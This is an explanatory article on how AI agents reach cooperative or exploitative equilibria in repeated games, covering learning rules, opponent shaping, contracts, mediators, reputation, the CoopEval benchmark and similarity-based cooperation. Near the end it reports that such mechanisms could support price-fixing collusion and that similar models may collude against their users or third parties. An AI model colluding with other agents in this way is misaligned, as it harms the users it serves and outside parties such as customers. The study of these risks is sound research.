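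Talk also changed how people responded to their partner, reducing the estimated share of unconditional defectors from 40% to almost none. When participants could chat before every round, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat against another person and unconditional cooperation against the AI, each used by an estimated 40%. People who cooperate unconditionally would be easy to exploit if the AI's owner gave it other instructions. But the AI rarely defected first, so conditional and unconditional cooperators would seldom have acted differently, and Anwar and Georgalos warn that the estimates cannot cleanly separate them. Participants almost always kept promises to cooperate, but they carried out threats to punish defection only about half the time.

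If talk matters this much, the discount factor at which cooperation becomes likely should depend on whether the players can talk. In *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, Andres (2024) derives a separate discount-factor threshold for players who communicate before choosing their strategies, and finds it useful for predicting cooperation in laboratory experiments. The language models in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* could also send each other messages, which may help explain why they cooperated much more consistently than models in some other experiments.

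### Learning that starts afresh when payoffs are poor

Agents that meet thousands of times can revise their beliefs, so the starting point may matter less than how they learn. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, analyse a learning rule that singles out particular equilibria. Time is divided into long blocks called epochs, and each epoch has four steps:

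1. Each agent plays many rounds with a fixed strategy and records what it observes.
2. With some fixed probability, it runs a statistical test of whether its belief about the others' strategies fits these observations.
3. If the belief fails the test, the agent draws a new one at random. If the belief passes, the agent usually keeps it, but sometimes explores by drawing a new one anyway. The better its current payoff, the less often it explores.
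4. It adopts a best response to its belief, slightly randomised so that better actions are more likely but no action is ruled out.

The probability of exploring is ξ raised to the power f(V). Here ξ (xi) is a small number, V is the payoff the agent expects under its current belief, and f is an increasing function that the designer chooses. Wang and Wu call f(V) the transformed value.

Suppose ξ = 0.01 and, for simplicity, f(V) is the average payoff per round. At mutual defection, each agent has a transformed value of 1 and explores after one passed test in 100. Under equal cooperation, each has a transformed value of 3 and explores after one passed test in a million. Under the alternating pattern, A has a transformed value of 4 and explores after one passed test in 100 million, while B has a transformed value of 1.5 and explores after one in 1,000.

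When an agent explores, it changes its strategy, which can make every other agent's belief wrong. The others then fail their tests and draw new beliefs too, and the agents keep changing beliefs until they happen on another set that fits. One agent is therefore enough to end an arrangement, and the agent with the lowest transformed value is by far the most likely to do so. B can end the alternating pattern by exploring, even if A is satisfied with it. Over a long period, the agents spend most of their time in whichever arrangement takes longest to break down.

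Wang and Wu prove this in the limit as ξ approaches zero. The agents then spend almost all their epochs in approximate equilibria that maximise the lowest transformed value among the players. If all agents use the same f, these equilibria maximise the payoff of the worst-off player. A welfare function could rank outcomes the same way, but no agent is trying to be fair. In the example, the agents end up in equal cooperation because none of them has much reason to leave it.

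The result changes if the agents explore differently. Suppose A's designer divides A's payoff by 5 before applying the rule, so that A explores much more often at any given payoff:

| Outcome | Average payoffs (A, B) | Lowest transformed value, same rule | Lowest transformed value, A's payoff divided by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual defection | 1, 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Equal cooperation | 3, 3 | 3 | 0.6 |
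| Alternating pattern | 4, 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Of these three outcomes, learning now selects the alternating pattern. A has the lowest transformed value in every outcome, so only A's payoff determines how long an arrangement lasts, and the agents end up where A does best. B's smaller payoff doesn't matter, because even with a payoff of 1.5, B explores far less often than A. An agent that is hard to satisfy can therefore obtain an exploitative equilibrium without threatening anyone or modelling its partner. If B's designer makes the same change, the learning rules match again and the agents return to equal cooperation.

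The units of reward matter for the same reason. Counting an agent's payoffs in cents instead of dollars doesn't change its preferences. But if f stays the same, the agent becomes less likely to explore, and the selected outcome shifts in its partner's favour.

The length of agents' memory can also affect the outcome. Wang and Wu's agents base their actions on a limited number of recent rounds, and lengthening that memory never lowers the lowest transformed value that learning selects. An agent with a longer memory can still do everything it could with a shorter one, and it can also support arrangements that need more history. When the agents are competing firms, longer memory makes collusion more likely, because the arrangements that are profitable for every firm are those in which they restrict output.

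### How far the assumptions fit deployed agents

Several of the theorem's assumptions are technical, such as payoffs that change smoothly when opponents change their strategies. Others limit where it applies:

- Each agent knows its own payoffs and how the game moves from one situation to the next.
- What it observes is informative enough to tell any two opposing strategies apart.
- From any arrangement, some change in one agent's belief can upset everyone's beliefs at once.
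- The tests make mistakes much more rarely than the agents explore.
- All agents hold their strategies fixed during the same epochs and, in repeated games, replay the opening rounds many times to collect data.

In the example with ξ = 0.01, the proof requires that a test be wrong no more than once in 100 trillion times. Epochs would have to be enormously long to achieve that, and the theorem describes what happens over very many epochs. Two companies would replace their agents long before then. The agents also need a belief about what the other does after each possible history, and two agents that remember ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma have more than a million of these. Wang and Wu acknowledge that coordinated epochs, restarts and the growing number of histories limit their method.

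Deployed agents share some features of the theorem's setting. A model's weights usually stay fixed between releases, which resembles an epoch, although companies don't synchronise their releases. Owners are also probably more likely to replace an agent that earns little, so the owner with the poorest results would be the most likely to disrupt an arrangement, as in the theorem. This is only an analogy, because owners don't redesign their agents at random and their tests are far less reliable than those in the theorem.

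### Learning to predict a partner

Wang and Wu's agents follow a purpose-built rule. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) asks what ordinary language models would do without special training for games. Kang builds on an older result in economics that players who learn to predict each other and respond optimally to their predictions end up playing close to a Nash equilibrium.

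Language models don't reliably choose the best action given what they believe, so Kang makes a weaker assumption about how the agent acts. The agent keeps a set of hypotheses about its partner's strategy and updates their probabilities as it observes play. It picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and plays a best response to it. While the agent is unsure, this can give it a lower expected payoff than the best action given all its beliefs. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the loss is at most the probability that two hypotheses picked independently in this way would differ. This limit is 0.5 when two hypotheses are equally likely and 0.18 when one of them has a probability of 90%, and it falls to zero as the agent becomes certain.

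The theorem requires each agent to eventually predict accurately how play will continue, and its own plan to eventually be close to a best response to that prediction. The agents' play then comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game, and stays that way. To meet these conditions, an agent must at least not have ruled out what its partner is actually doing. In Kang's version for agents that guess, the partner's true strategy must be on a finite list of hypotheses.

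This leaves the choice of equilibrium open, because agents can make accurate predictions in any of them. Take two agents with δ = 0.75 that respond optimally to their overall belief. If each initially assigns a 10% probability to the other playing grim trigger and 90% to permanent defection, both defect in the first round, because cooperating is optimal only if the probability of grim trigger is at least 20%. Each sees the other defect, concludes that it was right, and continues defecting. If the initial probability of grim trigger is 30%, both cooperate, and each again sees its expectation confirmed. The defecting agents never find out that their partner would have cooperated if it had been slightly more optimistic, because agents correct only the beliefs that are tested during play.

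### Qwen with three decision rules

Kang tested these ideas with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, playing against a copy of itself. A match lasted at least 200 rounds and then continued after each round with a probability of 0.75. There were five games, among them a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3 each for cooperation, 0 each for defection, and 5 and −5 when only one player defected. The model used one of three decision rules:

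- The basic rule had it choose an action directly, with its reasoning switched off.
- The predict-then-act rule had it predict the partner's next move and then choose its own.
- The planning rule had it name the strategy its partner seemed to be following. A procedure then simulated several possible strategies against that one and picked the best.

In one experiment, Kang measured how often late play (rounds 190 to 200) matched either a single-round equilibrium or the path of a chosen cooperative equilibrium. All three rules scored 100% in every game, except that the basic rule scored 0% in a game about buying goods of unknown quality. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, permanent defection and full cooperation both count as successes, so a score of 100% doesn't show which one the agents reached.

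In another experiment, agents using each of the three rules received a prompt that described a particular cooperative equilibrium, with an instruction to expect their partner to follow it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this meant cooperating, answering a defection with three rounds of defection, and then cooperating again. Agents using the planning rule followed the cooperative path 99.5% to 100% of the time, while agents using the other two rules never followed it in any game.

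A lack of trust cannot explain those zeros. With at least 200 rounds ahead, a 1% chance that the partner plays grim trigger is enough to make cooperation worthwhile for an agent that weights all rounds equally. But an agent that considers only the next round will defect whatever it believes about its partner, because defecting always gives a higher payoff in that round. Beliefs can select a cooperative equilibrium only if the agent takes later rounds into account.

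Kang also had the agents learn their payoffs from noisy private observations. The planning rule then followed the cooperative path 73% to 79% of the time, compared with at most 15% for the other rules.

These experiments are weaker evidence about the choice between cooperation and exploitation than their scores suggest. Kang's prompt supplied the belief that selects the equilibrium, so Kang describes the results as a test of whether agents can carry out an arrangement they already expect. The theorem would also allow the planning rule to carry out a lopsided arrangement if the prompt described one, but none of the experiments tried this on the Prisoner's Dilemma. The simulation procedure also did part of the planning, so the results don't show that the model would plan this way unaided. Both sides were copies using the same rule, so neither had a reasoning advantage to exploit.

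### Shaping how a partner learns

An agent that knows its partner is learning can try to influence what the partner learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping. The best-known early method is LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*.

Write θ_A and θ_B for the numbers that define each agent's strategy, such as its probability of cooperating after each possible previous round. An ordinary learner treats θ_B as fixed and adjusts θ_A in small steps that raise its own payoff, V_A(θ_A, θ_B). A LOLA agent expects B to take a learning step too, and so tries to raise

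V_A(θ_A, θ_B + Δθ_B),

where Δθ_B is the change B is about to make. B changes in whatever direction raises B's payoff, and that direction depends on θ_A. The LOLA agent can therefore benefit by altering what B will find profitable. If A defects regardless, B learns to defect. If A cooperates only after B has cooperated, B's payoff rises with its own cooperation, so B learns to cooperate and A gains later on. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, two LOLA agents learned a form of tit-for-tat and cooperated, while ordinary learners did not.

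Calculating the partner's next step is hard when the partner is a language model that belongs to someone else. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) introduced ShapeLLM, which learns to shape its partner's learning through interaction alone, without a formula for how the partner learns. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, matching pennies (where one player's gain is the other's loss) and the game of chicken, the shaping agents steered their partners toward outcomes that maximised the shapers' payoffs. Shaping led to outcomes that benefited both players in the stag hunt, where both do best by cooperating but cooperating alone is risky, and in a modified Prisoner's Dilemma.

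The method was the same in both groups of games, but the shaper's incentives differed. In the stag hunt, the best outcome for the shaper is also the best for its partner, so shaping only has to overcome the partner's caution. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper does better than under mutual cooperation if it sometimes defects while its partner cooperates. It only has to make cooperating slightly better for the partner than defecting, as an extortioner does.

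The partner's learning rule matters just as much. A shaper cannot influence an agent that never changes its strategy, so it can only play its best response. When both agents shape, each can make exploitation unprofitable for the other, as the two LOLA agents did, but they could also end up in mutual defection, as two extortioners do. An ordinary learner facing a shaper is most at risk of exploitation, because it treats its partner's behaviour as fixed and responds as well as it can.

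Wang and Wu found that the agent that changes its behaviour more often gets the better outcome. This seems to conflict with simulations of hosts and symbionts by Hilbe and colleagues, in which the side that adapted more slowly took most of the surplus. The results differ because the agents differ in what prompts them to change and what they do next. An ordinary learner that adapts quickly soon finds that its best reply to poor terms is to accept them, so learning faster does not protect it against exploitation. Wang and Wu's agent abandons poor terms even when it has no better reply, and its partner then has to start again too.

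## External mechanisms: reputation, mediators and contracts

An agent's builder decides its initial beliefs and how it learns. A platform where agents from many companies meet usually controls neither, but it can change the game they play by publishing each agent's record, offering a program that makes decisions on the agents' behalf, or enforcing contracts between them. These external mechanisms leave the agents' objectives unchanged.

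A mechanism can make cooperation an equilibrium, and it can also remove the other equilibria. Repeating a game makes cooperation an equilibrium for patient agents, but permanent defection remains one too. Mediators and contracts come closer to removing the defection equilibrium.

### A single round with a mediator or a contract

Suppose the two agents in the data trade meet only once, and either can hand its decision to a mediator, a program whose rule both agents know in advance. If both delegate, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one delegates, the mediator defects for it. With the standard payoffs, the game becomes:

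| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A delegates** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Delegating never earns less than defecting, and it earns 2 more when the other agent also delegates. Both delegating is therefore an equilibrium, even with no future rounds. Both defecting is also an equilibrium, but a weak one, because an agent that switches to delegating alone still earns 1. If A chooses between defecting and delegating, even a 1% chance that B delegates makes delegating the better choice. Under repetition with δ = 0.75, the corresponding threshold was 20%.

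A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose that when only one agent defects, it must pay the other t. The defector then gets 5 − t and the cooperator gets t, while the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection stay the same.

| Payment t | Each agent's best choice | Equilibrium payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Defect, whatever its partner does | 1, 1 |
| Between 1 and 2 | The opposite of what its partner does | Lopsided, such as 3.5 and 1.5 when t = 1.5 |
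| Above 2 | Cooperate, whatever its partner does | 3, 3 |

A payment of 1.5 creates an exploitative equilibrium in a single round. A defects, pays B, and keeps 3.5, while B cooperates because 1.5 is better than 1. The roles can also be reversed, and in a third equilibrium both agents randomise and average 2.25 each. Once the payment exceeds 2, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium, because each agent does best by cooperating whatever it expects the other to do.

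This assumes that the contract is already in force. If it requires both signatures, both agents could refuse to sign and then defect. That is again a weak equilibrium, because neither agent changes anything by signing alone. To remove this equilibrium completely, a platform would have to apply the contract to everyone who joins.

### Who gets the gain

Contracts can also make the division more lopsided than repetition allows. Suppose B must pay A 1.9 when both cooperate, and a lone defector must pay the other agent 4.5. Cooperation is then the best choice for each agent whatever the other does, so A earns 4.9 and B earns 1.1. B still gains by signing if the alternative is mutual defection. Under repetition, A could earn at most 4.33 per round and only a patient B would comply, whereas under this contract B complies even in a single round.

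Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, prove that if one agent can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium reaches the highest possible total payoff. The proposer receives that total minus what the others would get without a contract. With the standard payoffs and A as the proposer, A would get 6 − 1 = 5 and B would get 1, the same as under mutual defection. A can hold B to 1 and keep every additional unit, which makes the split unequal but also gives A a reason to propose the contract with the largest total.

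The guarantee fails when two or more agents can propose contracts. An agent may then use its own contract to improve what it would get by rejecting another agent's. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that designers who care about fairness limit the size of payments, although this may reduce the agents' total reward.

They also trained agents by reinforcement learning in groups of two, four and eight. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with contracts reached the best total at every group size. Agents that could only gift each other part of their reward did not, because voluntary gifts leave the game's equilibria unchanged. Harder environments required more careful training. In one of them, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and a contract can pay for each piece of waste removed. With four or eight agents, ordinary training fell short on this task, and agents did better when they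 first practised under randomly drawn contracts and only then learned which to propose and accept.

Contracts that take effect without the other side's consent can do harm. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2005), Jackson and Wilkie showed that players who can freely promise each other payments may end up worse off overall. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, illustrate this with a version of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other:

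| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **A goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The highest total payoff is 3, when A swerves and B goes straight. But A can make a binding promise to pay B 20 if that happens. A would then lose so much by swerving that it goes straight whatever B does, and B's best reply is to swerve. A gets 2 instead of 1, and B gets 0 instead of 2. An extortioner has to convince its partner that it will not relent, and the promise does this here without A ever having to pay.

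As a remedy, Geffner and colleagues propose that players make small, capped pledges in stages and continue only while everyone agrees. In one example, a joint project pays one player 10 and costs the other 3. The first player pledges 1 at each of six stages, leaving them with 4 and 3. If either player departs from the plan, both stop and return to the original equilibrium, which still holds because the pledges are small. Apart from some degenerate cases, this procedure can support any division of the highest total payoff that every player strictly prefers to the original equilibrium, but it does not determine which division the players choose.

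A mediator's designer faces a similar choice. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second agent can sacrifice its own payoff to raise the total. A mediator that only maximised the total had the second agent make this sacrifice, so that agent learned to defect instead of delegating, and both agents ended up defecting. A mediator constrained to keep delegation worthwhile did much better. But in the equilibrium with the highest total, the second agent sacrifices until it is indifferent between delegating and defecting, so the first agent gets the whole gain.

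Mediators also differ in how they treat agents that refuse to delegate. In an example from *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021), agents choose among restaurants with limited space. A punishing mediator sends everyone who delegated to the restaurant that the refuser picked, which overcrowds it and makes the evening worse for all of them. The paper's Pareto mediator changes delegating agents' choices only if none of them ends up worse off, so it cannot threaten refusers with this punishment.

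### One theorem for four mechanisms

The benchmark *CoopEval* presents one theorem that covers repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. If some combination of actions in a game would give every player strictly more than one of the game's Nash equilibria, then each of the four mechanisms has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with those higher payoffs. For repetition and reputation, the theorem also requires a high enough probability of another round.

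Every proof uses a form of grim trigger:

- Under repetition, any deviation brings a permanent return to the old equilibrium, as in Friedman's theorem.
- The mediator chooses the better actions if everyone delegates. Otherwise, it plays the old equilibrium for those who did.
- Under the contract, each player that does its part collects a large payment from every other player. If all do their part, the payments cancel out.
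- Under reputation, agents change partners every round and can see a new partner's record. Each starts with a good label and loses it by failing to cooperate with a partner whose label is good.

Defecting against an agent with a bad label is a justified punishment, so it must not damage the punisher's own label. To tell a punisher from a cheat, an agent has to know whom its partner faced and whom those agents had faced before. When records show only a partner's own recent rounds, *CoopEval* proves the weaker result that cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, though not necessarily a subgame-perfect one.

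Like the folk theorem, this one leaves open which equilibrium the agents will reach. *CoopEval* notes that always defecting and rejecting every contract remains subgame-perfect. The theorem may also support several better outcomes. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2 and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Undercutting drives both to 2, but the theorem supports both earning 3, 4 or 5. It doesn't cover payoffs of 4 and 1.5 in the data trade, because no single combination of actions produces them, but the folk theorem supports them under repetition.

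### What six models did with the mechanisms

To compare the mechanisms in practice, *CoopEval* held the games and models fixed and changed only the mechanism. The six contestants were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Besides the Traveler's Dilemma, they played three games:

- a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 2 each for cooperation, 1 each for defection, and 3 and 0 when only one player defected;
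- a public goods game, in which three players each decide whether to put 1 unit into a pool that grows by half and is then split equally;
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more while the other decides whether to share the returns.

The researchers told every model to maximise its own points. The prompts used neutral labels for the actions and did not name the games. The researchers ran every combination of models three times and collected over 50,000 decisions. Under repetition and reputation, the chance of another round was 80%, and the models saw the last three rounds. Under mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a design and all agents voted. The agents then decided whether to use the winning design.

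The scores below set universal defection at 0 and full cooperation at 1:

| Mechanism | All games | Prisoner's Dilemma | Traveler's Dilemma | Public goods | Trust | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.321 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.67 | – |
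| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.227 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.43 | – |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, only GPT-4o cooperated often. Contracts had the highest overall score, but most of their lead over mediation came from the public goods game. Contracts and mediation scored close to each other in the other three games, and repetition beat both in the trust game. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the choice of games.

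The last column shows a simulation of what might happen if users switched to whichever models earned the most. All models started with equal shares of the population, and those with higher payoffs gained share over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, this drove out GPT-4o and with it most of the remaining cooperation. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it drove out models that used the mechanism badly, and cooperation became nearly universal. The models did not learn during the simulation. The outcome depended on the starting population, because if every model had been an unconditional defector, the population would have stayed that way.

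The averages hide large differences between models. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, above the payoff for full cooperation, while Claude scored 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, although it could have secured 1 by rejecting the contract and keeping its unit. This suggests that Claude made a mistake rather than that play had reached an exploitative equilibrium, though the figure varied widely between repeats. *CoopEval* describes Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, a problem that usually disappeared once selection had removed the occasional defectors.

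The proposals also varied in quality. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the partner did. In the trust game, every model except Claude managed this only 50% to 67% of the time. But in most games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time, and one good proposal was often enough. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which helps explain why, before selection, contracts did better than mediation.

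### Why changing partners hurt

The two reputation variants did much worse than repetition, although the theorem gives the same guarantee for reputation with full records as for repetition. With changing partners, the models cooperated less with an agent that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against agents that had just defected. Reputation can sustain cooperation only if a good record brings better treatment, which apparently didn't happen here.

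Models cooperated less when they received records of their partners' partners, even though the theory requires such records. In further tests on the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation under reputation tended to be higher when another round was less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Cooperation under repetition was insensitive to the probability of another round.

Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that the mechanisms differ in how easily an agent can see what they change. A contract states the new incentives, and with a mediator the agent only has to decide whether to delegate. With reputation, the agent has to interpret a history, predict what it means for the next round, and work out a response. In line with this, the models mentioned uncertainty about the other players in their written reasoning far more often under reputation than under any other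 mechanism.

Tewolde, who co-led the benchmark, cautions that it tested particular implementations, not whole families of mechanisms. Contracts and mediation may have done well because of the voting procedure, and reputation may have done badly because the agents had no way to agree on what counts as bad behaviour. A platform could publish a simple label, computed by a fixed rule, instead of raw histories. This would remove most of the need for agents to interpret each other's records, but the benchmark did not test it.

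### Mechanisms or instructions

Tewolde uses these results to argue that platforms should work on the rules of interaction rather than on the agents' goals. The argument has four steps:

1. On an open platform, agents come from different providers and serve users with different goals, so the platform's designer cannot set their objectives.
2. Instructions to be cooperative help only when providers or users choose to give them, and such instructions may not survive pressure for higher individual payoffs.
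3. Without either instructions or mechanisms, recent models defect in single-round dilemmas.
4. A mechanism can make cooperation the best choice for an agent that cares only about its own payoff.

The experiment directly supports the third step. It also supports the fourth, since the models most often justified their decisions by their own payoff and rarely by the group's welfare. The evidence for the second step is that selection eliminated GPT-4o when there was no mechanism. How far instructions can change an agent's play is a separate question, because the argument assumes only that some participants will not have those instructions.

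Somebody still has to choose the mechanism. In the data trade, A would prefer the contract that pays A 4.9 and B 1.1, and B would prefer the reverse, so they would bargain over the contract instead of the gain. Geffner and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest a default, such as an equal split, for when there is no explicit agreement. Whoever sets the default then has great influence over the division, and the parties may disagree about which division is fair.

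*CoopEval* largely avoided this problem through its design. A mediator had to choose the same action for all agents that delegated, and a contract had to attach the same payment to an action for every agent. When everyone cooperated, the payments cancelled out, so no proposal could change how the payoffs were divided. The high scores for contracts and mediation therefore show that models can agree on a mechanism when they have little to disagree about.

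Mechanisms also need enforcement. In the model of Christoffersen and colleagues, a contract changes the agents' rewards directly, so they cannot break it. In the data trade, somebody would have to determine whether an agent had been careless with a batch and, if so, make that agent's owner pay. A mediator needs the authority to act for the agents that delegate to it, and those agents have to trust it to follow its published rule. Repetition requires much less, since the agents only need to see what their partner did and expect to meet again.

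Complexity can also be a drawback. In the stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even without a mechanism, GPT-4o and Qwen did about as badly with contracts as with no mechanism. The other mechanisms solved the problem for both models.

The most serious objection to these mechanisms is that they can harm people outside the game. The players in the Traveler's Dilemma are sellers, and the benchmark gives its highest score when both charge the maximum price. To their customers, the contract that raised the score from 0.06 to 0.71 would be a price-fixing agreement, although the models saw only numbers and not this story. *CoopEval* warns that its methods could support collusion, and Tewolde says that evaluations should cover who benefits and who is harmed. The argument for mechanisms therefore holds only for platforms that also protect people outside the game.

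### Similarity as a reason to cooperate

Two agents that run on the same model may have a reason to cooperate even without a contract or future rounds. If they tend to make the same decision, an agent that defects should expect its partner to defect too.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) turn this into an equilibrium concept. Let b be the probability that when A changes its strategy, B changes in the same way. Suppose both agents plan to cooperate and A considers defecting with a small probability ε. B would then defect with probability bε. With the standard payoffs, A gains 2 if it defects alone and loses 3 if B defects alone. (The chance that both defect is small enough to ignore.) A benefits from the change if 2ε > 3bε, so cooperation is stable when b is at least two thirds.

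If both agents instead plan to defect, A might consider cooperating with probability ε. A loses 1 if it alone cooperates and gains 4 if B alone does, so mutual defection is unstable once b exceeds one quarter. When b exceeds two thirds, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium in which both agents play the same strategy. For agents that reason this way, enough similarity makes cooperation possible and rules out mutual defection as an equilibrium.

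Philosophers disagree about whether agents should reason this way. Under evidential decision theory, A should choose the action that would lead it to expect the best outcome, taking into account what that action indicates about B's likely choice. Under causal decision theory, A should consider only what its action causes. Since A's choice has no effect on B's, A should defect however similar the two agents are.

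Kundu and colleagues told each of nine models how similar it was to its partner, on a scale from 0% to 100%, before a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs were the same as in the earlier benchmark, which puts the theoretical threshold for cooperation at 50%. Six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, and in its reasoning it tended to treat the partner as a separate decision-maker it could not influence. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity and not at all at 100%. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout. Cooperation became much harder with three players.

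A similarity score is a good reason to cooperate only if it predicts what the partner will do in the game. In a follow-up with five of the models, the researchers told the models what the score was based on, such as a personality test, a set of moral dilemmas or a difficult academic exam. The source made little difference. Gemini and Claude responded to the score even when it came from coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated these scores as noise, but still sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%.

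The models also overestimated how similar they were to others. On the academic exam, their answers differed so much that a score based on actual agreement led to almost universal defection, with an average payoff of 1.02. When each model instead judged the similarity itself from the other's answers and explanations, the average payoff rose to 1.62.

With similarity scores based on agreement about moral dilemmas or personality questions, the models achieved about 72% of the possible gain. Kundu and colleagues rank this second among the mechanisms, just above mediation, in what they call a rough comparison. But they tested similarity only in the Prisoner's Dilemma and compared it with the other mechanisms' averages over all four games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma alone, repetition achieved 77%, mediation 83% and contracts 84%, so similarity ranks fourth.

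Similarity signals can also be used to exploit an agent. If an agent cooperates whenever a similarity score is high, without checking where the score came from, a partner can fake a high score and then defect. Kundu and colleagues warn of such manipulation and advise against using scores that nobody can verify. Genuine similarity also has a drawback, since agents that recognise each other as alike may collude more easily against their users or third parties.

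## How the objective given to an agent changes the outcome

Contracts, mediators and reputation records change the game but not the agents' goals. An agent's owner can also change its goal. In the data trade, one company might tell its agent to earn as much as possible, another might ask for a deal that is good for both sides, and a third might want to get more from the deal than its supplier does. These instructions change which outcomes are stable, and telling an agent to consider the other side's interests does not always lead to a more equal outcome.

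### A weight on the partner's payoff

Suppose an agent gives every outcome a score and tries to make that score as high as possible:

score = own payoff + w × partner's payoff

The payoffs are what the owners receive, and the weight w sets how much the partner's payoff counts in the agent's objective. An agent with w = 0 is selfish, an agent with w = 1 maximises the sum of both payoffs, and an agent with a negative w treats its partner's losses as gains.

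With the standard payoffs, an agent whose partner cooperates scores 3 + 3w by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so cooperating is better once w exceeds 2/3. If the partner defects, the agent scores 5w by cooperating and 1 + w by defecting, so cooperating is better once w exceeds 1/4. When both agents have the same weight, a single round goes as follows:

| Weight w | Best reply to cooperation | Best reply to defection | Owners' payoffs in equilibrium |
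|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Defect | Defect | 1, 1 |
| Between 1/4 and 2/3 | Defect | Cooperate | 5, 0 or 0, 5 |
| Above 2/3 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3, 3 |

Kundu and colleagues' model of similar agents has the same two thresholds, with similarity in place of concern for the partner.

The middle range is the awkward one. At w = 0.5, the agents' scores are:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
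| **A cooperates** | 4.5, 4.5 | 2.5, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 2.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |

This is a game of Chicken, in which each agent does best by defecting if the other cooperates and cooperating if the other defects. Unless the agents randomise, one owner ends up with 5 and the other with 0, the most unequal result in the game, even though both agents care about each other. In another equilibrium, each agent cooperates with probability 2/3 and the owners average about 2.56.

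Suppose B is the agent that cooperates. Under B's own objective, this is an exploitative equilibrium, because defecting would lower B's score from 2.5 to 1.5. B's owner, however, gets 0 and would have got 1 if B had defected. The contract with a payment of 1.5 also produced a lopsided equilibrium in a single round, but the cooperating side received the payment. Here B's owner gets nothing, and B's score rises because A is doing well.

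If A is selfish and B has a weight of 0.5, the lopsided result is the only equilibrium. A defects whatever B does, and B's best reply is to cooperate, so A's owner gets 5 and B's owner gets 0. Raising B's weight to 1 doesn't change this. The same result can occur when A isn't selfish. With a weight of 0.5, A still defects against a fully caring B, because it scores 5 by defecting and only 4.5 by cooperating.

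### Punishments that caring agents will carry out

Repetition lets agents punish defection, but their objectives limit which punishments they are willing to carry out. Two selfish agents can sustain equal cooperation at a discount factor of 0.5 or more by threatening permanent mutual defection. Agents with a weight of 0.5 cannot credibly make that threat. Such an agent scores 1.5 per round under mutual defection but can get at least 2.5 by always cooperating, whatever its partner does, so permanent mutual defection is not an equilibrium at any discount factor.

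A short punishment works instead. Suppose that after any departure from mutual cooperation, both agents defect for one round and then resume cooperating. If either of them fails to defect in the punishment round, they repeat it. Two temptations remain:

- In a cooperative round, defecting gains an agent 0.5 now and costs it 3 in the next round, when it scores 1.5 instead of 4.5. It resists if δ ≥ 1/6.
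- In the punishment round, cooperating gains it 1 now and postpones the return to mutual cooperation, which again costs 3 in the next round. It resists if δ ≥ 1/3.

Equal cooperation is therefore subgame-perfect at any discount factor of 1/3 or higher, well below the threshold for selfish agents. Two selfish agents could not rely on such a mild punishment, because a defector would gain 2 and lose only 2δ.

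The lopsided outcome, in which A always defects and B always cooperates, is still an equilibrium no matter how patient the agents are, because each agent is giving its best reply in every round.

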